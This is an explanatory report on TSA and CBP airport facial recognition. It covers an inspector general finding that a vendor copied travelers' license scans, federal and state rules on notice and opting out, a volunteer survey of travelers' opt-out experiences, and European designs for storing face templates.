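TSA and the auditors held the same position on one of the three privacy recommendations. According to CaraComp, the other two were "open and resolved," as CBP's recommendations were after the Perceptics audit.

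It is unclear which of the three privacy recommendations was unresolved. They presumably address the failures the auditors found, some of which would be easier to fix than others. TSA could write a policy on its own, but tracking extractions might require the vendor to change the units' software. Confirming that old copies are gone might be impossible if neither TSA nor the vendor recorded them. In that case, TSA might get at most a search of the vendor's computers and a signed statement that nothing remained.

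Bureaucracy Times criticized TSA because it "still hasn't finished fixing" the problem, but the article came out nine days after the summary, too early to tell whether the agency was acting slowly. The article also pointed out that TSA's fact sheet did not mention the finding. The fact sheet's promise of deletion matches what the auditors found in routine operations, but a passenger reading it would not learn that a vendor had been able to copy documents during repairs.

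An agency's acceptance of a recommendation is also weak evidence that it has acted. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* covers a different classified audit, in which undercover investigators tried to get simulated weapons or explosives past TSA screeners. Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security secretary, testified that the department had implemented all of the audit's recommendations. CBS News reported that a March 4 memo from Cuffari to TSA's leaders undercut her testimony.

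### The separate audit of access controls

About two weeks after OIG-26-27, the inspector general published an audit of who could log in to TSA's computer systems. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*, the auditors found that TSA had not secured its privileged accounts, which let users do things ordinary staff can't, such as change security settings or other people's access. TSA had also failed to review each year who had access, and it did not consistently disable former employees' accounts.

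CaraComp adds that TSA had created service accounts without the required approvals. A service account is a login that software uses, for example to move files between two systems overnight. Nobody may notice if one has more access than it needs, because no particular employee uses it every day.

A similar audit found that all of CBP's more than 76,000 network users, including contractors, had access to one highly privileged service account, FedScoop reported in September. Any of them could have used it to change passwords, alter permissions or take over accounts that could reach sensitive data. The reports on TSA do not describe a single account open to everyone, so TSA's problem may have been less severe.

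The auditors warned that an attacker could use TSA's weaknesses to compromise its network, obtain sensitive information and cause "serious or catastrophic damage to operations and assets." They did not report that anyone had done this. They attributed the weaknesses to staff shortages, limited resources and time, and inadequate policies.

Wilkinson reported that TSA has since evaluated the permissions of its privileged accounts and started reviewing access every month. It was still developing a formal process for cutting off departing employees' access sooner. TSA needs both measures because a monthly review would limit how long a forgotten account stayed open, but somebody could misuse the account before the next review.

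Nothing public shows that this audit covered the CAT-2 units. Wilkinson describes networks, accounts and staff, but does not mention checkpoint cameras or document readers. Two open recommendations to TSA's chief information officer appear to come from the audit. They concern a single "High Value Asset," a federal label for an especially important information system. They call for documented approval before anyone gets privileged access to it, and for procedures to remove access for people who leave. They do not name the system, so it could support the checkpoints, but there is no evidence that it does.

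The two audits are less closely connected than some coverage suggests. CaraComp lists the account failures in an article about airport face scans, and *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* (Kimery, 2026) discusses them alongside TSA's growing use of biometrics. That context is reasonable, because a weakness in TSA's network could matter to any system connected to it. But a vendor's current technicians could still copy licenses after TSA closed former employees' accounts, and logging the vendor's extractions would not stop an attacker who had taken over a privileged account elsewhere on the network.

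## What must passengers be told, and when may they refuse?

TSA did not tell passengers that its vendor had extracted their documents, and it is not clear that any law required it to. Federal law treats an agency's authority to take a photograph, its duty to give notice and the passenger's right to refuse as separate matters. An agency may be allowed to photograph people without their consent but still have to tell them why. It may also let people refuse when no law requires it to, and it can usually withdraw that option later.

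### Authority to photograph passengers

CBP has explicit authority to collect biometrics, at least from foreigners. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), the rule that now governs photographs at the border, cites eight acts of Congress passed between 1996 and 2015 as its mandate for an entry-exit system. According to GAO, 8 U.S.C. 1365b(d) requires DHS to collect biometrics on departure from every category of people who must provide them on arrival. DHS's own regulations define those categories, so when the department widens the group it checks on arrival, it also widens the group Congress requires it to check on departure.

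TSA has no comparable mandate. In its Biometrics Roadmap, TSA relies on laws including section 109(a)(7) of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, the 2001 law that created the agency. That provision lets the head of TSA use voice stress analysis, biometrics or other technologies to keep a person from boarding if they might endanger the flight.

Critics argue that this is not enough. Papers, Please!, a website that campaigns against identity checks on travelers, says in *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025) that TSA has gone far beyond the powers Congress gave it. It cites a 2023 bill that would have barred TSA from using face recognition at airports until Congress expressly authorized it. The bill is weak evidence that TSA exceeded its powers, because members of Congress often propose to ban things that an agency can lawfully do.

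Critics have a better argument in the wording of section 109(a)(7), which is about stopping dangerous people, while the podium camera photographs nearly everyone. TSA can reply that it cannot find a dangerous person traveling under someone else's name unless it checks everyone's identity, and that officers already compared every face with a document by eye. Congress also knew about the technology, since in 2018 it required DHS to report on how TSA and CBP were using biometrics. That suggests it did not consider the trials plainly unlawful, though requiring a report does not amount to authorizing a program.

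Papers, Please! also says that no law or regulation requires air travelers to show any ID and that TSA has consistently admitted this in court, but that is at least debatable. A TSA regulation, 49 CFR 1540.107, bars passengers from the secure area if they are asked for an identity document for watch-list matching and don't present one, although TSA can make exceptions. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld an earlier ID policy, noting that passengers could choose a more thorough search instead.

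TSA seems to have fairly strong authority to run a check that passengers can decline, since the statute mentions biometrics. A mandatory photograph would be harder to defend. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so TSA could not count on a court accepting its interpretation.

### Notice under the Privacy Act

The Privacy Act requires two kinds of notice for a system of records. The agency must give one to each person it asks for information, on the form itself or on a sheet the person can keep. This notice has to state:

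- the legal authority for collecting the information
- whether providing it is mandatory or voluntary
- the main purpose
- the routine uses, meaning the standing reasons for which the agency may share it with outsiders
- what happens to someone who does not provide it

The agency must also publish a system of records notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. According to EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over DHS surveillance of protesters, the agency must name the system and its location, describe whose records are in it and what kind, list every routine use, and explain its practices on storage, access and disposal. Before using the information in a new way, it must give at least 30 days' notice and let the public comment.

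It is unclear whether either duty applies at the TSA podium. As EPIC points out, the Act treats a photograph as an identifier and defines "maintain" to include collecting and using. A picture that a CAT-2 unit holds for 20 seconds could therefore be a record. But the units may fall outside the Act's definition of a system of records, because TSA says it cannot use them to look anyone up.

Under this definition, a vendor's copy of the data may not be a system of records even if someone could use it to look people up. Suppose an engineer saves 500 license scans in a folder and names each file after the license number. Anyone with the folder could now look people up by that number, which was impossible on the original machine. But the folder would be a system of records only if it were under TSA's control and TSA, or the vendor operating it on TSA's behalf, actually looked people up that way.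 If TSA didn't know the folder existed, it could hardly have published a notice about it.

PreCheck members get notice earlier, when they apply. In a June 2026 notice about PreCheck applications, TSA said it uses applicants' data to support biometric identification at checkpoints, among other purposes. But the notice appeared in the Federal Register, which few people read before applying.

The Act clearly applies to some border records. The Automated Targeting System, which can hold a noncitizen's gate photograph for up to 14 days, has a 2012 system notice that is too detailed to fit on an ordinary gate sign. According to EPIC, the notice covers people entering, leaving or passing through the country. It allows CBP to share records with other federal agencies, state, local and tribal authorities, foreign governments and multilateral organizations.

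CBP treats green-card holders as noncitizens when it decides whether to take and keep their photographs, but they have the same Privacy Act rights as citizens. A French tourist must also be photographed but does not have those rights.

CBP officers also give a handout called a tear sheet to travelers who ask for it. According to DHS, it covers the legal authority, the purpose, the routine uses and the consequences of not providing information, which is close to the list in the Privacy Act. DHS concedes that some locations have not told travelers about the sheet, so travelers there may not know to ask.

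### Privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 fills part of the gap at the podium because it applies whether or not the agency looks people up by name. Section 208 requires an agency to assess privacy effects before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information. The assessment must explain what information the agency will collect and why, how the agency will use and secure it, who will receive it, and what chance, if any, people will have to consent. The agency must then publish the assessment if practicable.

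Section 208 requires agencies to describe any opportunity for passengers to consent, but not to offer one. An agency could therefore comply by writing that passengers have no choice.

CBP used to issue a separate assessment for each new phase of its matching service. In 2018 it combined them into a single document, according to Biometric Update's *CBP’s Biometric Traveler Verification Service is working but privacy implementation issues remain*. TSA had not done the same by May 2025. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) reports that the privacy board's staff recommended that TSA issue a comprehensive assessment.

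It is unclear whether TSA has done so since. Its website still refers readers to privacy impact assessments in the plural, which suggests it hasn't. A passenger who wants to know what happens to her license at the podium may have to piece the answer together from several documents, some written for trials that ended years ago.

Even a good assessment can describe only what the agency knows. If a TSA author believed that the units deleted everything, he or she would have written that in good faith, and passengers would not have learned about the vendor's copies.

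Outsiders also have trouble enforcing section 208. EPIC has sued several times over missing assessments. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in a 2017 case about a presidential commission on elections and in a 2019 case about the Commerce Department. It lost both because it had not shown that the missing assessment injured it or its members.

### Refusing at a TSA checkpoint

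TSA policy lets passengers decline the podium photograph, but no federal statute guarantees that right. A bill introduced in 2025 would do so. The privacy board's staff recommended that TSA keep the program voluntary, according to EPIC.

Such a policy can change, as it did with TSA's body scanners. When TSA introduced them, passengers could choose a pat-down instead. EPIC challenged the program, and in 2011 the appeals court in Washington ruled that TSA should have asked for public comment before making the scanners its main method of screening. The court let TSA keep using them while it sought comment. In December 2015, DHS updated the scanners' privacy impact assessment to say that TSA could require some passengers to go through them even if they asked for a pat-down.

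DHS thus cut back an opt-out by revising the document meant to tell people about it. TSA could try the same at the podium, perhaps starting with passengers whose documents look suspicious. Based on the 2011 ruling, opponents could reasonably argue that TSA must ask for comments before requiring a photograph from everyone. Asking for comments would slow the change and make it public, but TSA would not have to follow them. DHS received 320 comments on its border rule and adopted it without substantive changes.

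The Constitution probably offers passengers limited help. Courts generally allow airport screening without a warrant, individual suspicion or the passenger's consent, as long as the screening is reasonable. A passenger at the podium already has to show an officer her face and her license. She would have a stronger case against storing her photograph long-term, or using it to track her elsewhere, than against a comparison that takes a few seconds.

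Touchless ID is opt-in, so passengers must enroll before TSA can use it on them. Enrolled passengers can still refuse it by using an ordinary lane, where they can also opt out of the podium camera.

### Refusing at the border

The DHS border rule that took effect on December 26, 2025, allows the department to require a photograph from any noncitizen entering or leaving the country. DHS published the rule on October 27, almost five years after proposing it.

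According to GAO, the old regulations let DHS require biometrics from departing travelers only in pilot programs, at land crossings and at no more than 15 airports or seaports. They also exempted children under 14, people over 79, some Canadian visitors and holders of diplomatic visas. The new rule ends the pilot limits and applies the photograph requirement to everyone who is not a US citizen or national. Exemptions remain for other biometrics, such as fingerprints. An 82-year-old Canadian flying home from Florida can still decline to give fingerprints, but she has to let CBP photograph her if it asks.

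The regulation gives DHS considerable discretion. It permits a departure photograph to establish identity "or for other lawful purposes," as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit*. Biometric Update fairly calls this "extraordinary latitude," although DHS would still need some other legal basis to make a purpose lawful. Under the rule, DHS "may" require a photograph, so a traveler who leaves through a gate without a camera has not broken the rule. CBP expects to need three to five years to cover all commercial airports and seaports.

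US citizens can still refuse by telling the gate agent or CBP officer. DHS extends the same choice to US nationals who are not citizens, mainly people born in American Samoa. Green-card holders cannot refuse. A dual citizen who presents only a foreign passport can also lose this choice unless she proves her US citizenship.

US citizens may refuse the photograph, but they must still go through inspection. Under immigration law, officers may check the identity and citizenship of anyone entering or leaving the country, and a citizen generally needs a US passport to cross the border. DHS says it tries to prevent delays for citizens who opt out, but it acknowledges that some have complained that staff sent them for further inspection or told them they could not board.

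A citizen's right to refuse is firmer here than at the TSA podium. DHS describes that right as a policy in the explanatory part of the rule, but the photo requirement itself applies only to noncitizens, so DHS would presumably have to write a new regulation to make citizens' photographs compulsory. It once planned to do so, but CBP dropped the plan in December 2019 after objections from lawmakers and civil-liberties groups, Airport Technology reported. CBP said it had "no current plans" to require the photographs, which does not rule out requiring them later.

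### The missing directive

For a time, a department-wide policy also protected passengers who refused. DHS Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, governed all the department's uses of face recognition and face capture, the technology that finds and extracts a face from an image. It gave US citizens a right to opt out of specified uses outside law enforcement. It also barred DHS from targeting people solely for exercising their constitutional rights and from using the technology for indiscriminate or wide-scale tracking.

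According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*, the directive prohibited using a face match as the only basis for a civil enforcement action and required departmental officials to review and approve new uses.

The directive disappeared from DHS's website in February 2025, and it is unclear whether it is still in force. EPIC alleges that DHS rescinded it between February 14 and 19, and says the directive's web address still led to a "page not found" message in July 2026. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project says DHS's page on the directive is marked "archived content." Both accounts may be right, because EPIC's link goes to the directive itself, while the project may be describing a separate page about it.

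Neither account includes a rescission order. Removing a policy from a website does not necessarily cancel it. EPIC cites allegations that immigration agents have used face recognition on protesters and observers, and infers that DHS no longer follows the directive. But even if the allegations are true, the agents may have been violating a policy that was still in force.

In May 2025, the privacy board's staff asked DHS either to state whether the directive was controlling policy or to adopt a similar one promptly. Passengers can hardly rely on the directive at a checkpoint if a federal oversight body has to ask whether it is controlling.

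The directive also required the DHS chief privacy officer to review TSA's program for compliance, but the officer never did so. If DHS did rescind the directive in February 2025, the requirement lasted about 17 months. EPIC reported that TSA has not committed to giving oversight bodies the results of any future review.

DHS can review TSA without the directive. CBP's privacy office evaluated the agency's matching service in 2022, before the directive existed. It measured the service against CBP's privacy impact assessment, the department's privacy principles and one of CBP's own directives, according to HSToday. TSA has equivalents of at least the first two standards.

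### White House rules on AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets many of the rules for federal agencies, used to require them to let people decline certain AI-assisted decisions in favor of a human, where practicable. The requirement came from its March 2024 memorandum on AI. When the White House announced the policy, it used airports as an example, saying that travelers would still be able to refuse TSA's face recognition without delay or losing their place in line.

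OMB replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which dropped the opt-out. The new memorandum requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

TSA could argue that the podium does not qualify, because a passenger whom the software rejects gets a manual check. That argument is weaker for a one-to-many match that establishes who a person is. In either case, the memorandum directs agencies and does not give passengers a right to sue.

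### Can state law reach the vendor?

A few states regulate biometrics much more strictly than the federal government does. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Texas also requires notice and consent when a company captures biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

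The Illinois act exempts contractors working for state and local governments but has no similar exemption for federal contractors, so a passenger at Chicago O'Hare might seem to have a claim against the company behind the podium camera.

The US Constitution would probably defeat a claim based on the ordinary face check. A state may not directly regulate federal operations, and Illinois would come close to doing so if it required TSA's vendor to collect a signed release from every passenger. A contractor also generally avoids liability for work that the government lawfully authorized and directed, under a doctrine that dates from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). The Supreme Court held in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that this protection does not cover a contractor that violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

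A vendor is therefore most legally exposed when it does something the agency did not order, such as keeping passengers' facial data to improve a product for other customers. TSA has no policy on extractions, so the CAT-2 case is hard to predict. The vendor could argue that it broke no instruction, and a passenger could respond that TSA never authorized the copying.

The passenger would face another obstacle in Illinois. The state's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, so copying a license would not by itself violate the act. Computing a face template from the license portrait might, but no public evidence shows that the vendor did this with its copies.

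Airlines that photograph passengers for their own purposes, such as lounge admission, have less protection from state law than TSA's vendor does, because they are not doing the government's work. They could still argue that federal aviation law overrides state law.

### Must anyone tell passengers about a copy?

No federal law requires an agency to tell passengers each time a contractor copies their data. The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep an account of many disclosures and show it to people who ask, but only for records in a "system of records." Agencies also don't have to account for giving records to employees who need them for their work, and an agency would treat some contractors as employees for this purpose.

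OMB's 2017 memorandum on data breaches, M-17-12, defines a breach to include cases where an authorized user accesses personal information for an unauthorized purpose. After a breach, the agency must assess the risk of harm and decide whether to notify the people affected. When DHS declared the Perceptics theft a major incident, it had to notify Congress, but notifying individual travelers was a separate decision.

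DHS's contract language follows the same approach. A clause the department added in 2023 gives a contractor five business days to notify people once the contracting officer tells it to. Other laws may also require notice. Every state has a breach law, and these typically cover a name combined with a driver's license number. But a company that holds data on someone else's behalf usually has to tell only the owner of the data, and many of the laws exempt good-faith access by an employee or agent.

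Whether the copying was a breach therefore depends on why the vendor copied passengers' documents. If a technician saved a few scans to repair a reader and deleted them the next day, TSA could reasonably conclude that no breach had occurred. If a developer kept thousands of licenses to test future products, TSA would find it much harder to call that authorized maintenance. TSA did not track the extractions, so it may be unable to tell which happened.

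## Are passengers told in practice, and what does refusing protect?

TSA leaves it to passengers to tell the officer if they don't want to be photographed, and its web page *Facial Recognition and Digital Identity Solutions* promises that they will keep their place in line. Van der Velde reports that the agency says it posts signs about the choice and is adding a message to CAT-2 screens. When a passenger declines, the officer turns the camera off and does the manual check. TSA's fact sheet says this takes no longer and that passengers may decline "without recourse," presumably meaning without penalty. TSA also says it doesn't photograph anyone under 18.

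*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) quotes a 2020 privacy impact assessment in which TSA listed the risk that people might not know about the camera, then declared it mitigated. The agency reasoned that taking the photograph was "completely overt and obvious" because passengers had to pose for it, and that signs would explain the manual alternative. This reasoning holds only if passengers see the signs in time and realize that posing is optional.

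### CBP's signs and telephone line

The strongest evidence about notices concerns CBP. For its 2020 audit, GAO checked signs at the ports it visited, reviewed CBP's website and phoned its call center. The ports were not a representative sample, but the auditors saw the faults directly rather than relying on complaints.

At the Las Vegas airport in September 2019, a sign at one gate said CBP would hold US citizens' photographs for up to 14 days. A sign at another gate gave the correct limit, 12 hours, which CBP had adopted 14 months earlier. Officials said that printing signs was costly and that they couldn't replace every sign immediately after a change. A gate at the same airport had no sign, although face matching had been running there for about two months. Local CBP staff had signs in storage and put them up during the auditors' visit.

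At Port Canaveral, a Florida seaport, another CBP sign partly covered the notice. Elsewhere, the auditors found notices in small print just before areas where travelers couldn't use their phones, so travelers had little chance to look up more information.

The wording of CBP's airport signs was also unhelpful. The signs told people who didn't want to be photographed to see a CBP officer or gate agent and "request alternative procedures for identity verification." They didn't explain that the alternative was an ordinary passport check, and CBP officers are not usually at boarding gates. Privacy groups told GAO that staff had warned people of extra security checks, longer waits or even being denied boarding. CBP replied that the signs needed no more detail because declining had no consequences. But a sign saying so would have helped a passenger who had just heard the opposite from a gate agent.

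CBP's website and telephone line were no better. The website omitted two Arizona land crossings where trials had begun in 2018, and its list of locations was still incomplete in June 2020, a month after GAO had raised the problem. The auditors called the telephone line five times between November 2019 and January 2020. Either the line wasn't working or the operator didn't know where CBP was using facial recognition.

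CBP required airlines to post the signs but did not enforce the rule, and no one reliably checked for them. The program office said it was too small to inspect gates and relied on local officers. Those officers told GAO that they lacked the staff and that no policy required them to check each flight. Airlines also share gates, and those outside the program sometimes removed the signs for their own flights. The next participating airline then had to remember to put them back.

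GAO has since closed both of its recommendations on notices as implemented. By March 2021, CBP had created a website that listed its locations, added instructions for opting out and begun training call-center staff. GAO still considered the work on signs unfinished in July 2022. CBP surveyed its locations about the number, version and visibility of their signs, revised the wording and began shipping new signs by August. It sent GAO its updated procedures that December.

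In explaining why it closed the recommendations, GAO cites what CBP reported and documented but does not mention new visits to the gates. The faults from 2019 are therefore a poor guide to today's signs, but no published inspection shows how well the repairs worked.

GAO was more positive about TSA, which was still running trials. HSToday reported that auditors in Atlanta saw signs in English and Spanish at the entrance to the lane, and TSA staff there to answer questions. Notice could be quite different at a busy checkpoint without extra staff.

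### Few complaints, and no box to tick

The privacy board's staff examined TSA's program after it had grown well beyond trials. Their May 2025 report, as quoted by van der Velde, found "evidence that these policies have historically not been implemented consistently," referring to policies on notice and the right to decline. The board's access to agency records gives the finding some credibility, but the word "historically" leaves it unclear how much TSA had improved by then.

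According to Buolamwini and colleagues, the staff identified 97 complaints about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. TSA receives about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects, so roughly one in 6,000 was about facial recognition. But TSA's complaint forms had no category for facial recognition, so complaints were counted only if passengers mentioned the technology themselves. Passengers who never learned that the photograph was optional also had no reason to complain about losing the choice.

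The program was also much smaller at the time, operating at 16 airports according to senators who wrote to TSA in 2023. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that passengers were content, and even weaker evidence about passengers at the hundreds of airports where TSA has since installed cameras.

### What 420 travelers reported

Buolamwini and colleagues' report for the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of AI, draws on a survey that anyone could fill in on the group's website. The group circulated the survey through social media, email and newsletters in a campaign that also told travelers about their right to refuse. The survey received 864 responses from 2023 to June 2, 2025. The main analysis covers 420 of these, about flights from March 2024 onward at 91 airports, and leaves out reports about CBP and boarding gates. Researchers sorted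 the free-text answers into categories by hand.

| What respondents reported | Number out of 420 |
|---|---|
| Asked to opt out | 237 |
| Saw a sign about opting out | 187 |
| Received clear information at the airport | 109 |
| Had their face scanned before they could object | 82 |
| Asked to opt out, and an officer pressured or discouraged them | 56 |
| Asked to opt out, and an officer ignored or refused the request | 36 |
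| Heard from an officer that it was too late | 29 |
| Heard false information from an officer | 23 |
| Heard an officer ask for their consent | 4 |

The categories overlap. The false information included claims that the scan was mandatory, that TSA would list people who declined, and that officers would call the police.

Signs did not always help the people who saw them. Of the 187 who noticed one, 90 still said they had not received clear information. Most requests to opt out succeeded: 195 of the 237 people who asked avoided the scan, 29 did not, and 13 couldn't tell. (The 29 whose requests failed are a separate count from the 29 who heard that it was too late, though some people may be in both.)

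In two accounts from March 2025, travelers who asnot to be photographed at the Las Vegas airport described different treatment. One said an officer roped off the lane, left with the traveler's ID for five minutes, examined it for another five and then suggested allowing the photograph next time. The other asked to opt out and was told, "That's fine, you just have to tell me."

The survey cannot show how common either experience is. More than half of the respondents asked to opt out. If that were typical, officers would be checking most passengers by hand wherever TSA had installed the cameras. Of the 420 responses, 49 came from the airport in Boston, the Algorithmic Justice League's home city. The responses evidently came largely from people the campaign had reached, and a larger survey that recruited the same way would have the same problem.

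It isn't obvious which way this skews each figure. The survey probably overstates mistreatment, because a traveler whom an officer insulted has more reason to fill in a form than one who passed without trouble. People who follow a campaign about face scans are also more likely to look for signs, so the share of ordinary passengers who notice one could easily be lower than the survey's 44.5 percent.

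The survey is better evidence that these failures happen at all. TSA promises that every passenger can decline without penalty, but dozens of people described officers who did not honor that promise. Some may have misremembered or misunderstood, but the accounts are numerous and fit the privacy board staff's finding that practice was inconsistent. Several respondents also said that children were scanned, despite TSA's stated policy. Of the four people whom an officer asked for consent, one declined and said the officer then photographed their child.

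The survey's best-known result is the four requests for consent, usually reported as officers not telling 99 percent of travelers that they could opt out. The report treats asking for consent and mentioning the right to refuse as the same thing, but an officer could do either without the other. TSA also relies mainly on signs for notice, so an officer who says nothing may be following the agency's usual procedure, and the figure reflects the program's design as much as officers' behavior.

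The traveler-rights guide that gave the wrong airport count for CAT-2 also misattributed the survey figure to a DHS analysis and applied it to all passengers. Van der Velde checked the nearest DHS report, found no such count and traced the number to the survey.

In the survey's one comparison over time, respondents who flew after March 2024 were more likely to report seeing signs and receiving information than the 310 who had flown earlier. Verbal notice was rare in both periods. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the percentages themselves because both groups were the same kind of volunteers, although the campaign's audience may have changed.

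### When the camera turns on

A passenger has very little time to refuse at the podium, because inserting the document also turns on the camera. DHS's January 2025 report therefore advises people to speak up before they scan their credentials, as van der Velde notes. Passengers are already at the unit when they see the message on the CAT-2 screen, and someone who inserts a license before reading the screen may miss the chance to refuse.

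Signs further back in the line would help if people could read them from there. One traveler in San Francisco described an opt-out notice on a letter-size sheet that was legible only from directly in front of the scanner, while dozens of screens around the line showed other things.

Notices that send passengers to a website are of little use at that point. Buolamwini and colleagues followed a reference on TSA's Touchless ID page to the agency's privacy impact assessments and found a list of 48 documents, with the assessment on automated face matching in 40th place. Another entry named the checkpoint machine, but its documents dated from 2009 and 2013, before TSA began testing facial recognition.

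An officer who says it is "too late" to refuse may be wrong about the identity check, because the officer could still disregard the software's result and compare the face with the document by eye. That would respect only part of the passenger's choice, since the unit would already have taken the picture and perhaps computed a template from it.

### What refusal keeps out of the machine

A passenger who refuses in time keeps their live photograph out of the CAT-2 unit. The benefit is usually modest, since the unit should delete the photograph within seconds. Refusing matters more when TSA is running a test and keeping photographs to evaluate it, or when a fault or repair leaves data on the unit that should have been deleted. Refusing also means the software can't falsely reject the passenger.

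Passengers who refuse must still put their license or passport through the reader, so refusing doesn't protect them against the extraction that the inspector general reported. More than a year before the audit became public, four survey respondents had pointed out that their ID photographs, which are also pictures of their faces, went into the machine even when they opted out.

Refusing may not keep a passenger's face out of the camera's view either. Ten respondents said the cameras pointed toward the line and could capture people standing behind the passenger at the podium. It is unclear from their accounts whether the unit saves that background or crops it out.

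Touchless ID has nearly the opposite tradeoff from refusing the face scan. Its users normally don't put a document into the CAT-2 reader, but TSA keeps their photograph and passport details for longer. It might reasonably suit a passenger worried mainly about the vendor, but not one worried mainly about government use of face matching. Neither refusing the scan nor using Touchless ID removes both concerns.

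A US citizen who declines facial recognition at a boarding gate avoids giving CBP a new photograph to compare with the gallery for the flight. But CBP may already have computed a template from the citizen's passport picture when it assembled that gallery, and declining doesn't remove the template.

Buolamwini and colleagues also see a collective reason to refuse. They worry that routine airport scans will lower people's expectation of privacy elsewhere, such as at the entrances to government buildings, and US courts partly define privacy rights by what people can reasonably expect. One passenger's refusal would have almost no effect on this, but if many people declined, TSA would have to keep officers trained and available for manual checks and would find it harder to make photographs mandatory.

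### Opt-in or opt-out

TSA treats silence at the podium as agreement, but the survey gives some reason to doubt that passengers who say nothing have agreed. Of the 174 respondents who did not ask to opt out, 83 didn't know they could, 48 said the scan came too soon, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences. Only eight gave a plain "no." A random sample would surely include more people who didn't mind, but probably also many who didn't know they could opt out.

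A Senate bill, the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, would make manual document checks the default and use facial recognition only for passengers who opt in, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's 'facial recognition experiment'*. Airlines said the bill would undermine TSA's efforts to modernize security. Two industry groups, the Security Industry Association and the International Biometrics + Identity Association, argued that TSA is only automating a check it already has to make and that travelers can easily decline.

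Touchless ID is already opt-in, and five airlines (Alaska, American, Delta, Southwest and United) were taking part by January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But its users sign up ahead of time, and asking every passenger to choose at the podium could slow the line.

TSA's argument from speed is hard to reconcile with its promise that a manual check takes no longer. Switching the default would add little time unless manual checks are slower, in which case passengers who refuse already face a small delay. Both claims could be roughly true if the difference were too small for one traveler to notice. An extra three seconds for each of two million passengers a day, for example, would add almost 1,700 hours of checking across the country. TSA would need to publish timings from real checkpoints to settle this. In November 2024, a bipartisan group of 12 senators complained that the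 agency had not given Congress evidence that facial recognition was necessary to shorten waits or catch forged documents.

The security argument for opt-out is a little stronger, but an impostor can also decline the photograph and then has to fool only the officer. Opt-out matching catches impostors who agree to be photographed, perhaps because they fear that refusing would attract attention. That fear is justified only if refusals are rare and officers look harder at people who refuse, which is difficult to reconcile with a choice "without recourse." Under opt-in, an impostor could avoid the photograph without standing out. Opt-out therefore probably catches somewhat more impostors, but TSA cannot show how many more because it has no count of those it has caught.

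Many passengers would probably agree to a face scan if an officer asked them. In a 2025 Getronics survey of British air passengers, also described by Biometric Update, 53 percent said a smooth journey was their top priority, while 36 percent said protecting their data was their main concern. The survey did not cover TSA, but it suggests that some passengers would use an opt-in camera.

TSA could also keep the camera as the default and have officers mention the choice before taking the document. This would take a second or two per passenger and reach people who miss the signs or can't read them. It would also make the refusal rate more informative, because a low rate would no longer be partly due to passengers not knowing they could refuse.

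## Can faces be matched without a store that vendors can reach?

The podium's reader still scans the license of a passenger who refuses the photograph, so protection against a vendor has to come from the equipment's design. One approach is to leave no readable collection of faces for a vendor to copy. The software still needs a reference to compare with the live photograph, but the passenger could carry that reference or hold the only key that decrypts it.

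The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the European Union's national privacy regulators, compared four designs in its *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024). Airports in several countries were testing different systems, and France's regulator wanted all the regulators to judge them the same way. The opinion measured the designs against the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

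### Four places to keep a face template

The first design stores the template on the passenger's phone. The airport operator enrolls the passenger once, through an app or at a terminal, by checking an identity document and computing a template. It saves the template and identity details to the phone and keeps neither. At the checkpoint, the passenger shows an encrypted QR code, on the phone or printed on paper, to a pod, which is a stand with a scanner and a camera. The pod decrypts the code with the airport's key, compares the template one-to-one with the live face and deletes the data.

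The second design uses a central database at the airport, but each passenger's phone holds the key to that passenger's template. The operator adds a second layer of encryption with its own key. When the passenger shows the QR code, the pod sends an index number to the database, downloads the encrypted template, decrypts it locally, and compares it with the passenger's face. In the example the EDPB considered, the database kept a template for a year after the passenger's last flight.

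In the third design, the airport operator holds the templates and the keys. Passengers enroll for each flight, typically within 48 hours of departure. A central server runs a one-to-many search, comparing each face with those of everyone expected at the airport over several days. The operator deletes the data after takeoff.

In the fourth design, an airline or its supplier stores the templates in its own cloud and holds the keys. Passengers enroll once, and the airline may keep their templates for as long as they have an account. A search could cover every enrolled customer.

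The table shows what a dishonest or hacked vendor could obtain under each design, assuming it can read anything its own equipment decrypts.

| Location of the template | From the store | From a checkpoint machine |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's phone | Nothing, as there is no central store | Faces and identity details of passengers who use the machine during the breach |
| Airport database, passenger's key | Templates it cannot read | The same |
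| Airport database, airport's key | Templates and identity details of everyone enrolled for flights over several days | Live photographs |
| Airline's cloud | Potentially the same data for every enrolled customer | Live photographs |

The phone-based design has weak points too. If every pod held the same airport key, a technician who extracted it from one pod could read any QR code they managed to photograph. The company that writes the app could also add code that uploads the template. The EDPB recommended that a third party test the app's security and that the app exclude third-party software that collects data for other purposes.

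### What the European board concluded

The EDPB found the first two designs compatible in principle with the law if operators adopted a long list of safeguards and showed that nothing less intrusive worked as well. For the second design, it saw no justification for keeping templates for a year and recommended letting passengers choose a shorter period.

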